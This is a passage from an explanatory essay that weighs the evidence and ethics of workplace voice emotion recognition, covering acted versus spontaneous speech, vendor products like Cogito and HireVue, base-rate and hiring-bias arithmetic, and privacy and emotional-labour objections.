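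Words don't always reveal mood either. The Psychologist describes a study in which Jessie Sun and colleagues asked 185 American students to wear a recorder for a week. It captured 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes, and the students reported their emotions four times a day. Emotion-related words were a poor guide to mood, although other words may be more useful. The diary study probably did better because it asked people to talk about their feelings. People making a complaint by phone aren't asked to do that, so even the transcript's 0.36 could be too high for that setting.

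### Posed and spontaneous voices

Listening experiments have often found that people recognise emotion from speech, even though everyday voices reveal so little. Much of that evidence comes from acted speech. Juslin and Laukka's 2003 meta-analysis of 60 experiments found that posed voices convey distinct emotions to listeners. Critics replied that listeners could tell the emotions apart because the speakers were posing.

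Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, compared spontaneous and posed emotion using 1,877 voice clips from 23 collections in five European languages. In their first experiment, 32 listeners rated how much each speaker seemed to be feeling a genuine emotion, on a scale from 0 to 4. Spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 and posed ones 2.66, and the difference remained when the two kinds were matched for intensity. Listeners can therefore hear some difference between the two, which is a problem for anyone who trains a model on actors and uses it on customers.

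The acoustic differences were smaller. The researchers compared 13 acoustic measures in clips expressing anger, fear, happiness or sadness. Posing changed how emotion affected five measures at low intensity and three at medium intensity. For example, posed happy voices varied more in pitch than spontaneous ones at low intensity, and spontaneous angry speech was faster than posed angry speech. Most measures followed similar patterns in posed and spontaneous speech, so the claim that only actors produce distinct vocal patterns looks too strong.

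In the third experiment, 17 listeners chose from nine options for 60 spontaneous clips. On average, 72 per cent of them picked the same emotion for a high-intensity clip, 58 per cent for a medium one and 46 per cent for a low one. Juslin and colleagues conclude that strong feelings sound distinct while mild ones sound alike, and that earlier studies of natural speech had used mostly mild ones. This is a good reason not to dismiss the voice altogether, but the percentages measure only agreement among listeners. The researchers could not calculate accuracy because nobody knew the correct emotion for many of the clips. The spontaneous clips also contained more verbal clues, and the listeners understood some of the languages.

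*Can perceivers recognise emotions from spontaneous expressions?* (2018) provides further evidence that listeners can infer emotions from both posed and spontaneous expressions, including from sound alone. Perceived intensity mattered here too, particularly for the spontaneous ones. A system might therefore do better on a furious caller than on a mildly irritated one, but mild feeling is far more common in most working conversations.

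Leaving out clips whose emotion judges fail to recognise, as the public version of EMO-DB did, can also make acted speech seem more informative. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues point out that this reduces acoustic variety, so any vocal pattern a model finds in the remaining clips may be neater than it is in ordinary speech. *Faking It Isn't Making It* makes a more basic objection about posed faces. If the person posing felt nothing, an experiment can use the expression to study what people perceive, but not whether they identify a feeling correctly. The same applies to posed voices.

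### Barrett and colleagues' tests, and how far they apply to voices

The best-known review of whether expressions reveal feelings is about faces. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues from psychology, neuroscience and computer science published it in 2019. They asked whether the research was strong enough to support how technology companies, schools and others were using it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. The association's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report* says they examined more than 1,000 published findings.

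Three of their tests are useful for any sign of emotion. Consistency is how often people scowl when they feel angry. Specificity is whether they scowl mainly when angry, rather than when concentrating or in bright light. Generality is whether the findings hold for different people, situations and cultures. The first two are easy to confuse. Suppose 30 of 100 angry people raise their voices, and so do 20 of 100 people who aren't angry. A raised voice is then not very consistent, because 70 angry people don't show it, and not very specific, because 20 of the 50 people who raise their voices aren't angry.

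Barrett and colleagues concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but also express these emotions in many other ways, and scowl and smile for other reasons. Nobody can therefore confidently infer anger from a scowl alone. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a later meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people showed the expected facial expression in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, and the correlation between expression and emotion was 0.31.

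None of this directly measures voices, and voices could differ because bodily arousal can affect breathing and the larynx without any intention to communicate. A voice also changes continuously, so software can compare many moments instead of looking for one expression. But speakers need pitch, loudness and timing to convey the words themselves, so any change in the voice has more possible explanations besides emotion.

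Research on voices has produced similar results on the three tests, though it has not tested them as thoroughly. Studies disagree about which sounds accompany which emotion, and Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues call the idea of an acoustic signature for every emotion "illusory". Joy and anger share their most obvious vocal features, so specificity is poor. The differences between cultures and individuals described earlier limit generality. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech*, a systematic review by Schewski, Magimai Doss and colleagues (2025), also finds that research has been inconsistent in identifying reliable acoustic markers of stress and negative emotion. The smartphone correlations for tone, between 0.02 and 0.17, are lower than the average of 0.31 for faces, although the phone studies sampled ordinary days and the face studies examined emotional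 episodes.

### Replies from other theories of emotion

Barrett's own theory is that an emotion such as anger has no single bodily or vocal pattern, which would explain why researchers have failed to find one. In her view, people use the word "anger" for varied experiences, which the brain constructs from bodily sensations, past experience and the situation.

Basic-emotion theorists hold that anger, fear and a few other emotions are distinct states that evolved with their own expressions. They attribute variation in the expressions researchers record to social rules about what to show, people's efforts to control their feelings, cultural accents, differences in muscles, and measurement error. This could well be true, but it doesn't help a system that receives only the final sound. Call-centre agents work under unusually strict rules about what to show, so even if they all had a distinct angry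 voice, their training would teach them to hide it.

Appraisal theorists, including Scherer, hold that emotions come from how people evaluate events, for instance as new, pleasant, relevant to their goals or personally significant. Each evaluation can affect the body and therefore the voice. Two angry customers might sound different because one expected the bad news and the other didn't, and a model built to detect one angry voice would miss the pattern. But as Juslin and colleagues note, appraisal theories like Scherer's usually predict more specific vocal patterns than basic-emotion theory does. The inconsistent findings therefore count against these theories too, unless they arose because researchers grouped together people who had evaluated events differently. To find out, researchers would need to ask speakers how they evaluated the event as well as what they felt.

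Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner argue that expressions convey many more shades and blends of emotion than the usual handful of categories. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues describe a study in which Cowen, Keltner and others linked the acoustics of 2,519 speech samples, from 100 actors in five cultures, to 12 dimensions or categories of emotion. This is strong evidence against the view that voices convey only arousal. It doesn't show that voices reveal what speakers feel, because the speakers were actors and the emotions were those that listeners heard. *Mapping vocal emotion*, a study of vocal bursts (short sounds such as laughs and gasps), doesn't show this either, because it relates some ratings of the sounds to others, such as amusement to valence.

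These theorists disagree about what an emotion is, but a manager doesn't need to settle the dispute, because none of their theories implies that a low valence score on an ordinary call is enough to show that the speaker felt bad.

### Whether self-reports are a sound standard

Self-reports also have faults. The phone studies used one question per feeling, so a careless tap or an odd reading of the question counts as a change in emotion. In the diary study, people who reported more energy also tended to report more contentment (correlation 0.44). Koch and colleagues suspect that participants took "energy" to mean something like vitality, not arousal in the strict sense.

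A noisy standard lowers every correlation with it, and a standard formula estimates by how much:

correlation without noise = observed correlation ÷ √reliability

If the single question about contentment had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for that would raise the diary study's 0.15 for sound to 0.21. Even with a very poor reliability of 0.25, the corrected figure would be only 0.30. Noise in the answers also can't explain why transcripts did more than twice as well as sound measurements, since both were used to predict the same answers from the same people.

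People may also misreport their feelings on purpose. An employee who thinks a manager will see the answers has a reason to report being cheerful. And someone can be irritable without noticing it, so a colleague may be a better judge. When a rater and a speaker disagree, then, the rater isn't always wrong. But a supplier that argues its software is more accurate than speakers' own reports needs evidence besides the raters' labels, such as what the speakers did next.

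Outsiders can miss even feelings that people are willing to report. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the emotion labels that participants in customer-service conversations gave their own written messages with those given by independent annotators. In one recurring mismatch, participants reported annoyance and annotators labelled the message neutral. Written messages carry no tone of voice, so such mismatches may be more or less common on the telephone, but customers can hide annoyance there too.

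Bodily measures such as heart rate and sweating mostly reflect arousal, and they also respond to exercise, heat and caffeine. A fast pulse can't show whether someone is angry or delighted. Models that predict self-reported feelings from these signals often do no better than a simple average of earlier ratings. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* reports that facial expressions and bodily responses are not closely related. A heart monitor could help check a claim that someone is under strain, but a researcher would still need to ask what the person felt.

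### Claims that the evidence supports

A voice emotion system can support the claim "this sounds angry to most listeners", provided its raters resemble those listeners, but the claim is much safer for some clips than for others. In Giordano and colleagues' test on acted Italian speech, a model matched the listeners' choice for 92 per cent of the clips on which all five listeners agreed, but for only 44 per cent of those where the winning emotion got less than 60 per cent of the vote. "Most listeners" would also be false for the latter clips, so a supplier should report the expected share of listeners as well as the winning label.

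A system can also reasonably report that "this person sounds more energetic than usual" if it has enough of the person's earlier speech, recorded on the same equipment. This describes a change in the voice without identifying the cause, which might be excitement, a noisy office or caffeine.

None of the studies above provides the evidence needed to say "this person is angry" about a single ordinary call. A supplier that wants to make this claim could ask agents to report their feelings privately after a random sample of calls, using several questions for each feeling, and keep the answers from their managers. It should then check how closely the scores track changes in each agent's reported feelings, and whether they predict the answers better than that agent's average answer does. If the product is meant to read tone, the supplier should also show how much the scores improve on predictions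 made from transcripts of the same calls.

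## Working out what happens when scores decide hiring and evaluation

Employers use voice emotion systems mostly in call centres, to prompt agents during calls or grade them afterwards. Suppliers also offer to analyse recorded job interviews and to estimate how employees feel over a working day. The harm from an error depends on how the employer uses the score. An applicant can lose the job because of a mistakenly low rank, while a mistaken prompt to slow down does an agent little harm.

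### Scoring agents during calls

Cogito, now part of the call-centre software company Verint, says its software analyses more than 200 voice signals in real time and prompts agents as they talk. The New York Times described an agent at the insurer MetLife whose screen showed a speedometer when he talked too fast, a coffee cup when he sounded sleepy and a heart when he needed to show more empathy. Software can measure talking speed directly, but it has to infer sleepiness from the sound, and empathy requires an even bigger inference. The agent sees three similar icons and can't tell how much evidence supports each one.

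Verint also sells a product that gives every call a real-time score for the customer's experience and another for the employee's. As evidence, it reports that one health insurer's net promoter score, which measures how willing customers are to recommend a company, rose by 16 per cent after interventions that used these measurements. Best Practice AI's *Humana achieves 28 percent increase in customer satisfaction* repeats Cogito's similar claim about another insurer, along with a 63 per cent rise in employee engagement during calls. In Smart Customer Service's *Verint Launches CX/EX Scoring Bot*, a Verint manager calls the data "accurate and timely".

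Results like these matter to a business, but they don't show that the scores are accurate. Customers may be happier because agents slowed down and interrupted less, even if the software's readings of energy and empathy were wrong. A company could test this by giving some agents real prompts and others the same number of prompts at random moments. A successful trial would justify the coaching, but it wouldn't show that the scores distinguish good agents from bad ones. A manager would need evidence of that before using them in an appraisal. Kim, who covers technology for Tech Brew, concludes that workplace monitoring with AI is spreading before there is strong evidence that it improves work.

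### Monitoring mood, in products and in patents

Cogito's Employee Experience score is meant to predict how agents will feel at the end of a day of calls, according to Martechvibe's *Cogito Launches Employee Experience (EX) Score* and Futurum Group's *Continuous EX Measurement Allows for Increased Ability to Make Positive Change*. Cogito says the score combines emotion recognition with analysis of the conversation, and that managers can follow it for a single agent, a team or the whole organisation.

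This is a claim about felt emotion, so the evidence has to come from agents' own reports, not from customer satisfaction. Managers can also learn some of what the score is supposed to reveal without analysing anyone's voice. For example, Cogito says that back-to-back calls without breaks lower morale, and a manager can count those in the call log.

Much of the news about mood monitoring concerns patents. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (August 2026) lists filings by Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, but notes that most patents never become products. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* describes a consumer wearable that would tailor workouts to the owner's mood, so the Meta filing isn't about work. The Daily Upside's *Snap Patent Brings Emotion Detection to Workplace Surveillance* reports on a Snap application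 that, by contrast, uses call-centre employees as its example.

| Company | What exists | What it would analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Patent filing | Body language and expressions in meetings |
| Amazon | Patent filing | Emotion in the voice |
| Nvidia | Patent filing | Emotion in audio |
| Meta | Patent filing | The wearer's voice and surroundings |
| Snap | Patent filing | Emotions of staff, such as call-centre agents |
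| WeWork | Abandoned prototype | Facial expressions, with a plan to add voices |
| Cogito (Verint) | Product on sale | Agents' and customers' calls |
| Imentiv | Product on sale | Job candidates' faces and voices |

Patent applications are useful evidence of what inventors hope employers will do. *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023) examined patent applications for workplace systems. In *Emotion-tracking AI on the job*, published in The Conversation, Andalibi reports that the benefits inventors claim include help deciding whom to promote and fire.

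### HireVue and recorded interviews

HireVue records video of candidates answering set questions, and employers can choose to have software score the answers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. EPIC's *Consumer Cases* says HireVue had stated that it collected candidates' "intonation", "inflection" and "emotions", and that facial expressions made up 10 to 30 per cent of a score.

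In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had removed facial analysis. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* dates the change to March 2020 and reports the company's explanation that language analysis had improved until visual analysis no longer added significant value. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, cites HireVue's chief data scientist as saying that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25 per cent of a model's predictive power, and 4 per cent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. These figures don't contradict the earlier 10 to 30 per cent, because a feature's weight in a score is not the same as its contribution to prediction. But together they suggest that a candidate's face could change the score a good deal while adding almost nothing to its predictive power.

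EPIC (2021) and Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) both reported that HireVue would continue to analyse intonation after it stopped analysing faces. The 0.25 per cent figure seems to refer to visual data, so it doesn't measure how much tone contributed.

HireVue used to advertise its analysis of intonation, but its researchers later took a more cautious position. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, describes a set of assessments that score only the transcript and deliberately leave out pitch, cadence and tone. Liff and colleagues write that researchers need substantial evidence that such features improve prediction and have a negligible effect on differences between groups before anyone uses them in hiring. The paper doesn't establish what every HireVue product does. Any supplier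 still selling tone analysis to recruiters should be able to meet the same standard of evidence.

### Why most flags for a rare emotion are wrong

Suppose an employer screens 1,000 people for hostility and 50 of them, or 5 per cent, are truly hostile. The detector's sensitivity (its hit rate) is 70 per cent, so it flags 35 of the 50. Its specificity, the share of other people it correctly does not flag, is 80 per cent, so it wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 950, which is 190 people.

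share of flags that are right = 35 ÷ (35 + 190) = 16 per cent

Now suppose the model's specificity is only 70 per cent for speakers of some dialect. If hostility is just as rare among them, the model would flag 285 of every 1,000 wrongly and 35 correctly, so 11 per cent of flags would be correct. A speaker of this dialect who isn't hostile would have a 30 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 20 per cent for other people who aren't hostile.

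The low base rate of hostility is the main reason most of the first detector's flags are wrong. In a test with 500 hostile and 500 other speakers, 78 per cent of its flags would be right. A supplier could honestly quote that figure, and the employer would still find five flags in six wrong. With hostility at 5 per cent, the detector would need a specificity of about 96 per cent for half its flags to be right.

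Whether such a detector is useful depends on what employers do with its flags. If a supervisor just listens to the flagged calls, 16 per cent of them will be worth hearing, compared with 5 per cent of all calls. But if flags go on people's records, most of the people affected will have done nothing wrong. Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, told The Irish Times that cameras tracking expressions could be useful so long as employers don't use them for "negative feedback". The same reasoning applies to microphones.

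### How a strict cut enlarges a small gap

When employers rank people instead of flagging them, a difference between two groups' average scores can lead to very different pass rates. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, but one group averages 0.3 standard deviations lower. If the employer sets a cutoff that admits the top 10 per cent of the higher-scoring group, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above that group's average and 1.58 above the other's, so only 5.7 per cent of the lower-scoring group passes. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.57. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

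With a cut that admits half of the higher-scoring group, the same gap would give a ratio of 0.76. With a cut that admits 10 per cent of that group, a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations is enough to bring the ratio down to 0.8. Suppliers tend to call gaps of that size trivial. Liff and colleagues, for example, describe differences of up to 0.14 standard deviations in their main sample as minimal. That is a fair description of the averages, but at the 10 per cent cut a gap of 0.14 would give a ratio of 0.78.

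For *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2021), Booth, Hickman and colleagues asked 511 college students to record mock interviews. At least three trained raters judged how hireable each student seemed. The researchers then trained a model to predict the ratings from words, sound and facial movement. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the ratings, and the correlation was almost the same for women and men.

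The researchers then selected the top 10 per cent. Women and men had equal chances when the human ratings were used, but 11 per cent of women and 8 per cent of men were selected using the model's scores, a ratio of 0.70. Although the model was equally accurate for both sexes, it widened the average gap in women's favour from 0.11 to 0.37 standard deviations.

The 0.70 ratio is uncertain because it depends on so few people. It implies that about 36 women and 15 men were selected, and selecting two more men and two fewer women would have raised it to 0.84. The model also combined voice with words and faces, so the result can't show what tone contributed. An employer should calculate the ratio at its own cutoff, using far more applicants.

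### What a tone score can tell an employer about job performance

Suppose, as a last illustration, that an employer selects staff by a valence score, on the theory that people who feel positive work better. The score correlates with perceived emotion at 0.65, which is about what good models achieve on English podcasts. Perceived emotion correlates with felt emotion at 0.3, close to the agreement on valence in the MuSE recordings. Felt emotion correlates with job performance at 0.2, which is simply an assumption. If nothing else links the score to performance, the correlation between them is:

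0.65 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04

For scores that follow a bell curve, a standard formula converts a correlation r into the share of above-median performers an employer gets by choosing the top-scoring half of applicants:

share = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

If the correlation between scores and job performance is 0.04, 51 per cent of the people an employer chooses by score would be good performers, compared with 50 per cent if it chose at random. The employer would gain about one good performer in every hundred people chosen.

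Tone scores may well be linked to job performance in another way, however, because customers may respond to a cheerful voice whatever the agent feels. If perceived cheerfulness correlated with customers' ratings at 0.3, the score would correlate with those ratings at about 0.2, and 56 per cent of the top-scoring half would be above-median performers. This is the strongest case for using tone in hiring, but it applies only to jobs that involve talking to customers, and the employer would have to drop any claim about how applicants feel.

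An employer needs a study of its own kind of job, because multiplying plausible numbers can't settle how using the scores would affect hiring. The study should first establish what the work requires, since a cheerful voice may help in sales but do harm on a bereavement line. The employer should then record applicants' scores without using them, hire in the usual way and compare the scores with later performance. If it hired only high scorers, it would never learn how the others would have done.

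The measure of performance also has to be independent of the software. CX Today's *Verint Acquires Cogito, Develops a Bot That Scores Live Customer Conversations* says that Verint also sells bots that write and fill in quality scorecards for agents. If a tone score fed into such a scorecard, a correlation between the two would not show that tone predicts performance. The supplier should also show that tone predicts performance better than the transcript alone does, and that the tone score works for each group of applicants.

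Detecting a weak correlation takes a large sample. A study would need about 4,900 employees to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.04, compared with about 130 for a correlation of 0.24. A supplier that has followed up only a few dozen hires therefore can't tell a slightly useful score from a useless one.

### Validity studies of automated interviews

Published studies of automated interviews fall well short of this for tone. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2021), Hickman, Bosch and colleagues had students and paid online workers record 1,073 mock interviews across three samples. They trained some models to predict interviewers' ratings of each person's personality and others to predict the person's own ratings. The models used words, facial movement and the GeMAPS set of voice measurements. Another 99 people recorded two interviews each to test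 whether their scores stayed the same.

| Average correlation over five traits | Trained on interviewers' ratings | Trained on self-ratings |
|---|---|---|
| With the ratings, for new people in the same sample | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| With the ratings, in a sample with different questions | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Between one person's scores in two interviews | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The models predicted interviewers' ratings to some extent but hardly predicted people's ratings of themselves. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly with each other, from 0.09 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for extraversion.

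Voice mattered most for extraversion, where it received 38 per cent of the model's weight. Extraversion was also the trait predicted most accurately, at about 0.65, and people who spoke more loudly and quickly scored higher on it. Emotional stability, the trait closest to emotion, had the worst results. Its scores correlated at only 0.23 between a person's two interviews, and scores from models trained on different samples barely agreed (0.05). Two suppliers using reasonable methods could therefore give the same applicant unrelated scores for emotional stability.

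Hickman and colleagues compared their models with school grades and admission tests, and found some correlations of around 0.2. They had no data on job performance.

Liff and colleagues did have such data, from 1,124 workers at five organisations. Their scores were based on words alone, and the correlation with job performance averaged 0.24 overall and was 0.27 among call-centre workers. Most of the team worked for HireVue, but they studied real applicants and reported the correlations without the usual upward corrections. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.32 for structured interviews, in which people rate answers to set questions.

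| Basis for choosing the top half | Correlation with performance | Above-median performers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 50% |
| Tone, by way of felt emotion (illustration) | 0.04 | 51% |
| Transcript scored by HireVue's models | 0.24 | 58% |
| Structured interview rated by people | 0.32 | 60% |

The evidence therefore supports some automated interviews, but a supplier of tone analysis can't cite it for its own product, because the only scores here shown to be linked to job performance came from systems whose makers had left tone out.

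### Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

Suppliers and employers often reply that a person makes the final decision, which can help a good deal. Suppose a supervisor listens to all 225 people flagged in the hostility example, and judges as accurately as the detector but independently of it. The supervisor would confirm about 25 of the 35 hostile people and 38 of the 190 others. About 39 per cent of those confirmed would be hostile, compared with 16 per cent of those flagged, but half of all the hostile people would be missed.

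Keeping human review independent of the model is difficult. A supervisor who has just read "hostile" on a screen may hear hostility in an ambiguous voice. One who mishears a dialect the way the model's raters did would approve the same wrong flags. Reviewers also usually see only what the software passes on. If a recruiter interviews only the top-ranked tenth of applicants, nobody reconsiders the rest.

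None of the studies described here measured how often managers overrule an emotion score, but the available evidence is not reassuring. In The Conversation, Andalibi writes that some employers use the technology as though it were flawless. Boyd and Andalibi warn that its failures can be invisible and still influence important decisions. A rejected applicant rarely learns why, and the employer never finds out how that person would have performed, so neither can correct the mistake.

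HireVue divided the work between software and people more sensibly. An audit found that its software had difficulty with very short answers, such as "I don't know", and flagged those interviews for human reviewers. Minority candidates gave such answers more often, so the arrangement treated groups differently, but it kept the software from scoring people it couldn't assess. An employer that relies on human review should have reviewers listen before they see the score, give them time and authority to disagree, and record how often they do, since the review has little effect if they almost never overrule the software.

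### Whether averaging over many calls solves the problem

Averaging scores across several answers makes them steadier. When applicants took Liff and colleagues' assessments twice, their scores correlated at 0.72 on average. For communication, which the software scored across about five answers instead of one, the correlation was 0.82. If errors on separate answers were independent, the usual formula would give about 0.93. Some errors probably affected the whole interview, although communication may also be easier or harder to score than other skills.

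In the job-performance example, though, even measuring perceived emotion perfectly would raise only the first correlation, from 0.65 to 1. The chain would then give a correlation of 0.06 instead of 0.04, and 52 per cent of the top half would be above-median performers.

Averaging can make a group gap more harmful. Suppose the software rates the lower-scoring group in the earlier example 0.3 standard deviations less positive on every call, and half the variation in single-call scores is noise. Averaging hundreds of calls removes the noise and brings everyone's scores closer together, so the same gap is now 0.42 standard deviations. A cutoff that admits the top 10 per cent of the higher-scoring group then admits 4.4 per cent of the other, and the ratio of their selection rates falls from 0.57 to 0.44.

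### The comparison with human interviewers

Defenders of automated scoring also point out, correctly, that human interviewers are biased. An employer that rejects software may go back to something worse, such as an unplanned chat with whichever manager is free. Kahn makes this point in HireVue's favour. Software also gives a recording the same score every time, testers can run thousands of recordings through it, and developers can penalise group differences in training. Liff and colleagues used such a penalty, and report that group differences in their scores were no larger than those in trained raters' judgments. They also estimate that automated scoring would save a company with 25,000 applicants a year about 12,500 hours of rating.

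A model that learns from human ratings may also learn the raters' prejudices. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) describes a dataset of 733 simulated student interviews that includes voice measurements such as loudness and jitter. Three research assistants rated "hireability" on a five-point scale, and a model trained on those ratings would apply three people's opinions to every applicant it scored. *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (2019) found that demographic characteristics noticeably affected models of interview ratings, although they correlated little with the features that ought to matter. Booth and colleagues cite a mock-interview experiment in which software often rated men well above women on qualities such as enthusiasm and competence. The researchers who ran it suspected that the human ratings reflected gender stereotypes.

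Booth and colleagues' model produced a gap in selection that its human raters had not. So software may reduce human bias, copy it or add to it, and the only way to find out which is to test the particular system.

The comparison also depends on which human process the employer has in mind. Judging by the figures above, structured interviews predict performance slightly better than HireVue's transcript scores. However, the figures come from different studies, and Liff and colleagues had no human ratings of the workers whose performance they tracked. An employer worried about biased interviewers can adopt set questions and rating scales without analysing anyone's tone.

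### How people change their voices in response

People who know that software is listening have a reason to perform for it. Cogito openly asks agents to do this, using the coffee cup prompt to tell them to sound livelier. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023), based on interviews with 15 US workers, concludes that the technology may enforce emotional labour, the work of displaying the feelings that an employer expects, and that workers may put on emotions in response. *Emotion AI will not fix workplace*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes interviews with 14 job seekers who had experience of such systems and worried about having to display emotions that felt unnatural but might score well.

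Both studies are small and rely on what people say, and neither measured anyone's voice. But the prospect is plausible, and better technology wouldn't remove it. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* relays a warning that if the software worked, employees would have the extra task of getting it to rate them as cheerful enough.

Such performances also make the measurement less reliable. WeWork's prototype gave high happiness scores to uncomfortable smiles. A mood monitor that gives higher scores to lively speech could make the same mistake with an exhausted agent who has learned to sound lively to avoid the coffee-cup prompt. The manager would then see good morale in a team that needed rest. A supplier that validated its score before agents began receiving prompts should therefore repeat the study afterwards.

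In hiring, applicants who know which qualities of voice raise their score have an advantage. With Hickman and colleagues' extraversion models, they would speak louder and faster. A supplier could measure the effect by interviewing volunteers twice and telling half of them, before the second interview, which qualities raise the score. If their scores rise more than the other volunteers' but their answers are no better, the scores partly reflect inside knowledge.

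## Weighing the ethical objections

Better accuracy would answer some ethical objections to scoring people's voices, but not others. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, discusses systems that predict people's emotions without enough information, a problem that technical progress may solve. But Farina argues that accurate predictions would create a different danger by making it easier to manipulate people and restrict their choices. One way to sort the objections is to ask which would still apply to a detector that always identified a speaker's feelings correctly.

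### Objections that depend on error

The simplest objection is that a tone score is weak evidence of what people feel or how well they work. Decisions about someone's job should rest on sound evidence that is relevant to the work, so an employer that relies on tone scores treats people unfairly. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, makes a similar argument in TIME about software that reads faces, and it applies equally to voices. Many countries require thorough testing of medicines and vaccines, and Crawford wants the same for AI systems, especially those that already affect people's lives.

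Managers also rely on bad evidence, as defenders can point out. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* quotes Mark Gray, who wanted to improve hiring at Airtame, a company of about 100 people, and felt that decisions often came from liking a candidate rather than judging them more competent. Software is at least more consistent, but so are structured interviews, and software can spread its mistakes further. If a popular product misjudges an applicant's voice, the applicant may get a low score from every employer that uses it, whereas a capricious manager affects only one team.

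Errors may also burden some people more than others. If people with flat, hoarse or accented voices get more wrong scores, and nothing about their work justifies the difference, the system is unjust to them even if it is accurate on average. Developers may reply that they can measure and often reduce such gaps.

That reply doesn't fully answer *Don't go reading my emotions* (2025), which warns of "emotional imperialism", where a dominant group imposes its emotional norms on a marginalised group and treats that group's norms as inferior. A perfect detector could report that a quiet autistic employee was interested and content, and the employer could still prefer people who show more enthusiasm.

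A third objection concerns the right to challenge a score:

1. An employer should not penalise people for something they have no fair way to dispute.
2. An agent whom the software labels irritable usually has only their own word as evidence of what they felt.
3. If the employer trusts the software over the agent's word, the agent has no fair way to dispute the label.
4. So the employer should not penalise agents for such labels.

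Roemmich and colleagues say that fair use may require commitments that include letting people contest emotion data. An employer could meet part of this objection by playing the recording to the agent and to a reviewer who hasn't seen the score. This could reasonably settle how the agent sounded, but not what the agent felt. A perfect detector would prevent false accusations, but agents would still need a chance to explain themselves, because one who really was angry might have just listened to ten minutes of racist abuse.

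### The comparison with physiognomy

Physiognomy is the practice of inferring people's inner characteristics from their outward appearance. Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI is reviving this discredited and racist pseudoscience. They define physiognomic AI as software that infers or ranks such things as people's character, capabilities and future social outcomes from their physical or behavioural characteristics, including the voice. Applied to emotion, their argument is:

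1. Nobody can reliably judge people's character and capabilities from external characteristics, and it is unjust to try.
2. Emotion analysis does this.
3. So lawmakers should abolish it instead of waiting for it to improve.

Stark and Hutson reject the reply that developers only need better data: "All the data in the world cannot salvage conceptual and moral bankruptcy." Crawford and colleagues have also warned that emotion recognition is reviving physiognomic ideas, according to the AI Now Institute's *Artificial intelligence experts issue urgent warning against facial scanning*.

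The second premise is the weak one. Anger on one call is a passing state, not a character trait, and a raised voice is better evidence of anger than the shape of a nose is of dishonesty. The comparison is much stronger when an employer infers a trait from a state, for instance by concluding from a few flat-sounding calls that an agent lacks ambition.

Stark and Hutson accept that critics will accuse them of grouping seemingly benign tools with harmful ones. They answer that many common technologies rely on physiognomic principles, and that every physiognomic system could discriminate and so needs close regulatory scrutiny. This is a good argument for examining every use, but not for abolishing them all.

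### Objections that a perfect detector would not answer

The privacy objection applies even when a score is correct:

1. People are entitled to decide who knows what they feel, unless someone else has a good claim to know.
2. An employer has a good claim to know how an agent treats customers, but rarely to know what the agent feels.
3. A system that detects felt emotion gives the employer this knowledge anyway.
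4. So it wrongs the agent, and greater accuracy makes the wrong worse.

Roemmich and colleagues call what is at stake "emotional privacy", and Andalibi argues in *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025) that it should be a civil right. The conflict is older than AI. Roemmich and colleagues report that US employers were widely using lie detectors, including voice stress analysers, by the late 1970s.

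Some defenders of emotion recognition argue that social life would be better if people's feelings were easier to see. Prégent (2026) disputes this in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* and defends the social value of emotional expressions. For example, a frightened nurse who sounds calm may be helping the patient.

Defenders can also point out that colleagues hear one another's moods all day. But a colleague usually lets a moment of irritation pass, while software can store it until the next appraisal. Under Helen Nissenbaum's privacy theory of contextual integrity, this difference matters because information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people share it, and a remark between colleagues doesn't normally go into a personnel file.

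Employers can largely answer the privacy objection to scoring tone on calls if they measure only how agents sound to customers, because that is part of the service they pay agents to provide. This answer doesn't apply to products that claim to show how agents feel, such as Cogito's Employee Experience score.

Another objection is that scoring workers' tone of voice may pressure them to display particular feelings. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" and developed the idea in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study of flight attendants. Hochschild distinguished surface acting, in which workers change what they show, from deep acting, in which they try to change what they feel, and argued that this work can estrange people from their own emotions. If emotional labour harms people in this way, and constant scoring makes them do more of it, employers need a good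 reason to impose the scoring.

Stark and Hoey (2019) argue in *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems* that a model that claims to describe emotion also prescribes it, because people adjust themselves to fit a measure that is supposedly objective but in fact partial. HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of ‘emotional AI’ at work* quotes Emine Akar, a research fellow at the Institute for the Future of Work, who similarly warns that machines may "begin to discipline us".

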